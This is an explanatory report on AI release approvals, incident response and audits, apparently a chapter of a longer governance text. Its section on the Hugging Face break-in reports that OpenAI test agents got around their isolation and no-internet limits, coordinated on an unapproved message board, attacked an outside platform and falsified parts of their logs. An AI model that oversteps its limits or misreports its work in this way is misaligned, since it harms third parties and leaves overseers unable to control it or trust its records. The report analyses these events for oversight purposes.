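In February 2023, after Microsoft had opened the new Bing to a limited set of users, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Users in India appear to have received hostile replies from it months earlier, Fortune (2023) reported. A small trial is supposed to reveal such faults before a wider launch, but it is useful only if the results reach someone who will act on them. Microsoft launched the chatbot even though OpenAI had also warned it about the risks of adding the unreleased model to Bing,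 according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

Skipped reviews also make a committee look more effective than it is. Suppose a committee catches 80% of the seriously defective systems it examines, but 15% of defective systems never reach it. The true miss rate is then 15% plus a fifth of the other 85%, or 32%, instead of the 20% in the committee's own records. It could be higher if the teams that avoid review tend to have the riskiest projects. The most reliable remedy is to have the release software block any product without a recorded approval from reaching customers. That is harder when two companies each have access to the model, as they evidently did here.

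### Meta's approved chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its AI products. The document recorded approvals from legal, public policy and engineering staff, including Meta's chief ethicist, according to the Reuters article in Global News.

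The policy allowed the AI to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (quoted in TechBriefly, 2025). Its examples included calling an eight-year-old child's body a "treasure" (The Decoder, 2025).

In this case, the approvers themselves had signed a standard that allowed the harm. A mistake like this can affect later checks too. Suppose a contractor checks 1,000 chatbot replies against the standards and 20 of them flirt with a child. Because the standards allow those replies, a contractor who follows them will report no violations. A committee that receives the report will have no reason to delay the launch, and an auditor who checks whether the team followed the standards will find that it did.

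The document set out what Meta's chatbots were permitted to do, so it doesn't show how often they behaved this way. It also doesn't show whether each approver read the examples about children. Signing off on a 200-page document as a whole is a poor way to approve its worst parts, because lawyers may read it for liability and engineers for feasibility, and each may assume that the ethicist has dealt with the rest. Senator Markey's office (2025) later published a letter asking Meta how it had produced and approved the document and how staff added examples. A company could reduce the problem by having a named person approve each of the most troubling permissions separately.

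Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman told Reuters that the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies. TechBriefly reported that by the end of September 2025, revised guidelines barred giving minors advice about intimacy and romantic roleplay when the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one.

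### Release conditions that companies rewrite

A company can also pass an approval gate by changing its requirements. The leading laboratories' policies for catastrophic risks are voluntary, and the companies have revised them several times. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. OpenAI published its framework three months later.

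| Date | Policy | Condition for pausing or releasing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1 | Pause training or hold back a release if the safeguards for the model's level are not ready |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Release a model only if its risk, with safeguards, is "medium" or lower |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Release a model with "High" capability only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm; requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
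| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Security at the third level no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | No general promise to stop alone; regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals instead |

Both versions of OpenAI's policy let the company release a dangerous model once its safeguards are good enough, and they differ mainly in how they describe that standard. The clause about rivals is the larger change. OpenAI attached conditions to it: the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

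TIME magazine reported in February 2026 that version 3 of Anthropic's policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if the company's leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Three more revisions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

The companies have serious reasons for wanting flexibility. They wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the dangers, and Anthropic found that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. It also concluded that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help, so a promise to stop until those measures were ready might have meant stopping indefinitely.

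Competition is the other reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping model training while competitors raced ahead. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks companies need to slow down, and he wants legislation to limit the pace for everyone.

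Critics reply that a promise is worth little if the company can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. A company will tend to keep such a promise as long as doing so hurts it less than the embarrassment of changing it. Delaying a launch hurts a company far more when several rivals are weeks behind than when none is close. A company is therefore most likely to withdraw the promise in a close race, when it is also most tempted to rush the safety work. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, raised another worry with TIME about version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which is that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

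Relaxing a requirement can be a correction or an excuse, and the timing helps to show which. Anthropic relaxed its rule on insiders about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the third level of safeguards. The narrower rule may have been more realistic, but outsiders have little reason to assume so when a company changes a requirement just before it has to meet it. Companies could address this by applying looser conditions only to models whose training has not yet begun.

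Anthropic publishes each version of its framework with a marked-up comparison to the last, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also archives goals that the company has completed or changed. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match the results of its outside bug hunters, and the company recorded this as completed in October 2026. Publication makes it harder for a company to weaken its commitments unnoticed, but missing a goal's target date does not stop a launch.

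### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic would meet it if AI-assisted research doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The concern is that models could improve faster than people can test them or build safeguards.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing, which Zinner quotes, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on the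 behaviour of current ones.

The day before the filing, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Approving models one at a time therefore has a weakness, because each new model can pass its own review while the series as a whole improves too quickly for the reviewers.

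The statement did not lead Anthropic to withdraw the model it had just released. In its 19 October roadmap, the company had already acknowledged that policies on dangerous releases might also need to address the pace of development. It planned a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic met the threshold about two months before that deadline.

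On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came 20 days after the filing and addresses a closely related worry, but the timing does not prove that the threshold caused it. Holding back a release also does not necessarily slow the company's internal research, which is what AI would accelerate. Outsiders will learn more about the pause from how it ends, especially if Anthropic publishes the evidence that persuades it to resume.

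### Launches that reviewers stopped or changed

Anthropic's pause is costly because the company sells access to its models. Documented cases of a review stopping a particular product are harder to find, but there are some. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had considered building an AI system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. An internal review committee voted against the project because it feared the system would perpetuate racial and gender bias, and Google turned the client down. This is close to the ideal case, since the reviewers refused before any borrower was affected and the company gave up a paying customer.

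More often, a review changes a product. Microsoft put its Custom Neural Voice, which can imitate a real person's voice, through its Sensitive Uses process, then limited who could buy it and for what purposes. In June 2022, when Microsoft published its Responsible AI Standard, it said it would retire features of its face-analysis service that inferred people's emotions, age and gender. These features were already on the market, so they had passed earlier approval checks.

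Claude Opus 4 is the best example of a laboratory's release policy changing a launch. Before releasing the model in May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic released it with the third level of safeguards, including filters designed to block such help, without waiting for proof that they were necessary. The policy had this effect even though a test result was ambiguous, which is when a company would find it easiest to do nothing.

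OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight models in July 2025, and Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests. Anyone can download and modify such models, so the company could not have recalled them after release. It released them in August. The delay was probably worthwhile, but outsiders can't tell whether safety was the only reason for it or whether a reviewer insisted on it.

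OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after incidents. The first pause came in July, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work. The second came in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pauses show that OpenAI will stop expensive work under pressure, but not that its reviewers would have stopped it beforehand. In April 2025, the company launched its GPT-4o update despite some testers' misgivings.

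These cases are probably not typical, because a company has more reason to publicise a responsible refusal than a warning it ignored. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety protocols, including the joint board with Microsoft, rarely seemed to slow anything down. A committee that never refuses may still do some good if teams fix problems or drop bad ideas because they expect a hard review.

Since 2024 the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has had the power to delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, whether it had ever halted a release. He declined to answer, saying the committee's proceedings were confidential.

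## Monitoring and incident plans after launch

A policy also has to deal with defective systems that get past its tests and approvals. Monitoring should reveal that something has gone wrong, and a good incident plan can then limit the harm, even from a defect that nobody foresaw.

### A chatbot incident, step by step

After an update, a large online retailer's chatbot might start telling some customers that they have missed the deadline for a refund when they still have a week left. An incident plan takes the staff through six steps: detect, judge severity, contain, notify, repair and learn.

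Staff might detect the fault through complaints, an odd fall in refund requests, or a wrong answer in a random sample of conversations. Clause RS3.1 of Microsoft's 2022 Standard required each team to list its monitoring methods, including a way for the public to send feedback. Public feedback matters for a hiring tool because rejected applicants are not the vendor's customers and might otherwise have nobody to write to.

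Whoever is on call that weekend then judges how serious the fault is. This is easier if the plan defines severity levels and lists whom to contact for each one. Clause RS3.2 called for similar detail, including how teams would rank events and which ones they would pass to the Office of Responsible AI. The plan should also let the person on call act alone, because if only a vice president can take the chatbot offline, the fault continues until someone reaches her.

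Staff can contain the fault before they know its cause by restoring the previous version, switching off answers about refunds, or sending customers with refund questions to human agents. The last option works only if the retailer has enough agents, and a call centre of 40 people cannot take over from a chatbot that serves thousands of customers an hour.

The retailer also has to quickly notify the customers who got the wrong answer, because their real deadline is a week away. It then has to fix the chatbot and compensate anyone who gave up on a valid claim. It can find those people only if it kept records of the conversations.

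Finally, staff work out why the release tests missed the fault. Adding the refund question to the test set would prevent a repeat of this exact mistake, but the review would be more useful if staff also asked why nobody read any of the new version's conversations until the weekend.

### A rollback time that nobody has measured

Microsoft's clause RS2.3 covered failures that a team had not predicted. The team had to document how it would roll back the system, switch off individual features, update each model, and tell customers and users what had changed. For the first three, it also had to record how long the change might take to apply "across all endpoints", meaning everywhere the product runs.

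Asking for a rollback time is better than asking only for a plan, because an engineer who has to give a figure may remember the client that runs its own copy of the software. But the clause set no maximum, so a team that wrote "three weeks" would have complied. It also did not require the team to try a rollback, so a team could write "four hours" after a short conversation and a reviewer could not check the figure.

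Suppose the retailer's team wrote "four hours" in its incident plan and then tested a rollback. The old version loads in 20 minutes but cannot read customer records in the update's new format. Only one engineer knows how to convert them, and she is on holiday, so the rollback takes 31 hours. The team writes a conversion script and trains two more people, and the next test takes three hours.

After the second attempt, the company has measured its ability to roll back instead of estimating it. It could require a successful rollback in under four hours before launch and every six months afterwards, and allow no further updates until the team manages it. The drill takes some staff time and may briefly interrupt the service, but that is a small burden compared with discovering the format problem during a real incident.

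### Harm adds up by the hour

A simple model shows which delays matter most:

harm ≈ harmful events per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to contain)

Suppose the chatbot gives 2,000 customers an hour the wrong deadline. Staff take 48 hours to detect the fault, six to decide on a rollback and 24 to complete it. Over those 78 hours, the chatbot gives 156,000 wrong answers.

| Change to the response | Total wrong answers | Saved |
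|---|---|---|
| None | 156,000 | – |
| Halve the time to decide | 150,000 | 6,000 |
| Halve the time to roll back | 132,000 | 24,000 |
| Halve the time to detect | 108,000 | 48,000 |
| Give the update to only 5% of customers at first | 7,800 | 148,200 |

Halving the detection time saves more than halving the rollback time because detection takes twice as long. A company should also consider what each improvement requires. Halving the decision time saves the least, but it may require only a sentence in the plan allowing the on-call engineer to start a rollback.

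The last row assumes that staff still notice the fault within 48 hours. If they rely on complaints, a fault that affects a twentieth as many people could take 20 times as long to notice. The total would then be about 99,000, even if the company had not yet released the update to everyone. A small release helps much more if staff monitor it closely.

Staff can also contain a fault in stages. If they can install a filter that stops 80% of the wrong answers within an hour, the system will give 9,200 wrong answers over the other 23 hours of the rollback instead of 46,000. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o, when it changed the system prompt before starting its day-long rollback.

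### Harm that a fast response cannot undo

In the model, every hour is equally harmful and the harm ends with containment. This is roughly true of wrong refund advice, since the retailer can pay people later. But if the chatbot had revealed customers' home addresses, a rollback would not protect a woman whose violent former husband now had hers. Even if staff detected and contained the fault within an hour, 2,000 addresses would already have been revealed. For this kind of harm, a company has to rely on release tests and on limiting what the system can reach, for example by giving the chatbot no access to addresses.

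Some harms also accelerate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they went from their first foothold to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report. An average hourly rate of harm would badly understate the value of stopping such an attack early.

The model also needs a detection time, and some faults may never be detected. Most customers would probably believe a chatbot that told them they had missed a deadline. If one in 100,000 of those affected complains, the retailer will receive a complaint about every 50 hours. If staff investigate after the third complaint, they will start after roughly 150 hours, when the fault will have affected 300,000 people. A rejected job applicant is even less likely to complain, because she sees only her own result.

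Random checks avoid this problem. If one conversation in 200 contains the wrong deadline, a reviewer who reads 200 random conversations a day has a 63% chance of seeing at least one on the first day, and 87% by the end of the second. She would still have to look up the order date to recognise the mistake, because nothing in the answer looks wrong. To detect bias in a hiring tool, staff have to compare selection rates instead. If they do that once a month, the bias can continue for weeks before anyone measures it.

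### How many companies rehearse

Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) surveyed 950 senior US business leaders between 23 February and 18 March 2026. Only 20% reported having a tested plan for responding to AI failures, although nearly three in four reported piloting, scaling or running AI agents with access to company data and processes. According to the firm's press release, companies usually have incident playbooks but have not adapted them for AI.

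Grant Thornton sells advisory services, so it benefits if executives conclude they are unprepared. The answers are self-reported, and about three quarters of the respondents worked in operations or finance. Some may not have known about a drill the engineers ran, while others may have counted a general cybersecurity exercise. "Tested" could mean anything from a two-hour discussion to a real rollback. The 20% is therefore a rough figure, though it seems unlikely that most large companies regularly practise for AI failures without their leaders noticing.

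Independent studies of whether rehearsal shortens AI incidents seem to be lacking, so the case for it rests mostly on common sense and on what individual drills uncover. A company can at least produce its own evidence by running exercises that measure different parts of the response. Staff who talk through an imaginary incident will find out who believes they have the authority to stop the system and how long that decision takes. A live rollback measures containment. To measure detection, a manager could plant a harmless fault in a small share of conversations without telling the monitoring team, and record how long the team takes to find it.

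### What Cruise told its regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise detected this quickly, and many of its employees knew about the dragging by the next day, when the company met its regulators. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to rely on a video of the crash to inform the regulators. They played it over a poor internet connection and did not say that the car had dragged the pedestrian. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

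Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to repair the software. But it later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over incomplete crash reports, and in November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. Cruise's disclosures gave regulators a reason to doubt its later statements, but they do not explain everything that followed, because the crash might have led to restrictions even if the company had been frank.

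An incident plan can reduce this risk by assigning one person to write down the worst known fact and confirm that each regulator has received it. Cruise would have satisfied a plan that only required notifying the regulator within 24 hours, because it met with regulators the next day.

### Waymo's second freeway pause

Waymo, another robotaxi company, had trouble with the repair step. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break.

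Waymo did more to contain the problem than the law required. It complied with the order, then voluntarily stopped freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed the cars' performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered these rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The cars continued to run on city streets. This is close to turning off a feature, as described in RS2.3, and it let Waymo remove the dangerous use without withdrawing the whole service.

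However, similar incidents had happened on 18 May. The DMV then imposed a restriction and Waymo took corrective steps, but cars still drove into construction zones where people were working. Either those steps failed, or they worked only for closures like the ones in May. Either way, someone decided the cars were ready to return to freeways before the evidence was good enough.

The DMV says the new restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, so the regulator decides when Waymo can return to freeways. A company could set a similar condition in its own incident plan, returning a repaired system to service only after it passes a test that the faulty version fails. For Waymo, that test should include road closures laid out differently from those in the incidents, or the company may fix the same fault one road at a time.

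### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had intended the AI agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

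The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | Does not stop the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a cyber test and the agents' message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
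| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal service | Takes the service offline and rebuilds it; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Contacts it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | Begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | Informs Hugging Face; announces it publicly on 21 July |

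OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the break-in. The company acknowledges that its responses to early signs, and the way staff passed them on, contributed to the incident. On 5 July the leaders of the response did not know how significant the message board was, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. The rebuild also resembled Waymo's repair in May. It removed the faults OpenAI had found, but within about a day of the restart the agents had reached the internet by another route.

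Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and was already responding when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took a week to learn of the breach. In terms of the model above, OpenAI's detection time was so long that Hugging Face began containment before OpenAI knew about the breach.

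The decision of 27 June is easier to understand if most alerts turn out to be harmless. Suppose a team receives 650 alerts in three months, and one is serious. Stopping work for every alert would be impractical. But if half an hour of investigation clears 95% of the false alarms, about 32 remain alongside the serious one. An alert that staff still cannot explain then has a 3% chance of being serious, about 20 times its initial chance, which could well justify a pause.

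OpenAI now has a rule of this kind, under which responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The rule would have required a pause on 27 June, since that alert was real, but only if staff had rated it most severe. OpenAI is also defining severity and deciding who may stop a run or approve a restart, and the 30-minute rule would be much weaker without those decisions.

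OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company used what it learned from the incident to make the system better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so it will probably do less well on an incident that looks different. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so a plan that relies on logs should keep a copy that the agents cannot change.

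OpenAI's disclosure compares well with Cruise's. OpenAI named its own models the day after making the connection, before it had finished investigating. OpenAI (2026) first announced that the agents were trying to obtain test solutions, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Early notices often contain such mistakes. It is much better for a company to publish what it believes and correct it later than to wait, provided it doesn't leave out the worst facts it already knows.

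A release gate could not have prevented this incident, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had stronger safeguards for its public products but did not apply them to these tests. It had a good reason to remove some of them, which was to measure what the models could do. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which can run without affecting the score.

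OpenAI has since moved this requirement earlier. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning during all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Other developers could do the same by allowing a model's first run with access to tools only after they have working monitoring and a tested way to stop the run.

METR's investigation is little help in judging how OpenAI's staff behaved. Its three-person team spent six days at the company and examined the agents, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The only detailed account of why people let the test continue therefore comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing those decisions.

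### Legal deadlines for reporting

A company's incident plan may also have to meet legal deadlines. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. The EU AI Act sets deadlines for high-risk systems and a separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
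| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Other serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |

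The EU's reporting deadlines are outer limits, and a company should report sooner if it has established a likely link between its system and the harm. Because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, makers of hiring tools will probably not face these deadlines until December 2027. For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

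The definitions leave out many incidents. SB 53 mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a chatbot that causes 156,000 people to lose their refunds would not qualify. Even the break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult case, because nobody was hurt. It might count under a category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

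All the fixed deadlines start when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. This is fair, since a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. But it means that OpenAI's slow detection in July would not have counted toward the 15 days, and a company with no monitoring could go years without missing a deadline.

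## Checking that the checks were done

Most of the records that a policy produces come from the people whose work they describe. A team can tick the box for a bias test it never ran, and the approver will probably believe it. In an audit, someone outside the project team checks whether the team met the stated requirements. How much the audit can reveal depends on what the auditor can see, who pays for the work and who decides whether outsiders read the result.

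### Who checks, and what they can see

| Checker | What they can usually see | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | Almost everything, including drafts and failed tests | The company | The company, which seldom does |
| Outside auditor on contract | Whatever the contract covers | The company or its supplier | Usually the company |
| Certification body | Policies, interviews and a sample of records | The company | The company shows the certificate and keeps the detailed report |
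| Government inspector | Whatever the law allows the agency to demand | Mostly taxpayers | The agency, apart from confidential material |

An internal auditor has the best chance of discovering that the imaginary hiring tool missed its own limit, because she can compare the data scientist's 30-page report with the one slide that the vice president saw. But she works for the same chief executive as the product team, and customers will probably never read her findings. An outside auditor is more independent but has less access to the company. If the contract only requires him to confirm that fairness testing took place, he can do that from the slide alone.

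An audit's result also depends on who chooses the projects to check. If 50 of a company's 500 projects skipped a required test, an auditor who picks 20 projects at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. If only ten projects skipped it, the chance is about a third. If the company picks the 20 projects, the auditor may find none in either case.

### What an ISO certificate covers

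Companies often show customers a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. To get one, a company first decides which of its products and offices the certificate will cover. It then goes through the standard's list of 38 controls, such as assessing a system's impact on individuals, and justifies any it leaves out. Auditors from a certification body read the documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. The company must correct any major failing before it gets the certificate, but the auditors can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

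The certificate is evidence that the company has a working process for managing its AI risks, but the auditors do not test the products, so it is not evidence that any particular product is safe. For example, a company could allow its hiring tool's selection rates for men and women to differ by up to ten percentage points, document its reasons and review the limit every year. If the tool then selected 30% of men and 21% of women, the auditors would find that the process had worked as described.

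The certificate still has some value to a customer, because a company with no real process would struggle to produce a year of dated minutes, test records and corrections for an auditor. But a customer who wants to know about one product should check that the certificate covers it, then ask for that product's test results.

### New York City's bias audit law

New York City requires a test of the tool itself. Its Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The city council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The text, rules and official guidance collected in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) set out three duties:

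- An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year. The audit reports the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two.
- Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website. The summary has to stay there for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.
- The employer must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and what the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

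An employer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The law therefore has a trigger, required evidence and a consequence for employers that skip the audit, but no standard for the result. According to the city's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions" after a bad result. In the city's own example of a proper audit, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and gives above-median scores to 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women, an impact ratio of 0.33. The example has only 16 Hispanic men and 12 Asian women, so chance could explain much of the gap. But even with thousands of people in each group, the employer could publish the ratio and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The employer might still break federal, state or city discrimination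 law, which other agencies enforce.

Employers also have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters read only the top of a ranked list could sincerely believe that the recruiters' judgement counts for more than the ranking.

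The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a job with the employer or vendor, or a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor hires the auditor, so the audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

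For tools that score applicants, a Local Law 144 audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. In the bell-curve example from the section on bias testing, the audit would report the impact ratio of about 0.90 near the median but not the 0.77 at the stricter cut-off.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data, which blurs differences between jobs and between employers. Suppose a tool has an impact ratio of 0.70 at each of two employers. It picks 20% of men and 14% of women at the first, and 60% of men and 42% of women at the second. If 600 men and 400 women apply to the first, and 400 men and 600 women to the second, the pooled rates are 36% for men and 30.8% for women. Both employers can then publish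 the pooled ratio of 0.86.

### Looking for audits at 391 employers

Later in 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices as part of *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites, as a keen applicant might. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, the students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

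The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without an audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have put the audit somewhere hard to find. It could also have emailed its notices, which the students would not have seen because they didn't apply for jobs. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

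When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of shop or warehouse staff.

The audits that the researchers found looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, although the employer might have stopped using the tool in New York.

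Selective publication could easily explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers each have one tool audited, and half get a bad result. If 20 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, and only two of the 50 with bad results do, 20 of the 22 published audits (91%) will show good results.

An employer with a bad audit result has a strong reason not to publish it. The researchers put the maximum penalty for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit would give plaintiffs evidence. A city could weaken this incentive by raising the penalties or by having auditors file every result directly with the city.

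### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every published audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 116 audits from 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is a share of audits, so it isn't directly comparable to the Cornell study's nine out of 386 individual ratios. The 13 distinct reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of all reports of that length would contain at least one. In the larger collection, all the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than sex alone.

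Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits far more applicants had left this out than had given it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all of these applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected every one. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If these applicants instead had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%. These are worst cases, so the true shares are probably lower, but a reported ratio of 0.85 is weak evidence that the true ratio is at least 0.8 when half the applicants' data is missing.

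Some audits barely tested the tool. When an employer has too little data of its own, an auditor may use "test data", for which the city requires only an explanation. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Like the lottery in the section on bias testing, such scores will usually look fair, whatever the real tool does.

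The published audits had other visible faults. An impact ratio, as the law defines it, cannot exceed one, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one that did. The law also requires the date when the employer began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits. They found a 2024 version for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier result. The researchers recommend that future laws require employers to file audits with the enforcing agency, which would keep them all in one public place.

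An inspector with a spreadsheet could have caught several of these faults in an afternoon.

### The State Comptroller audits the city

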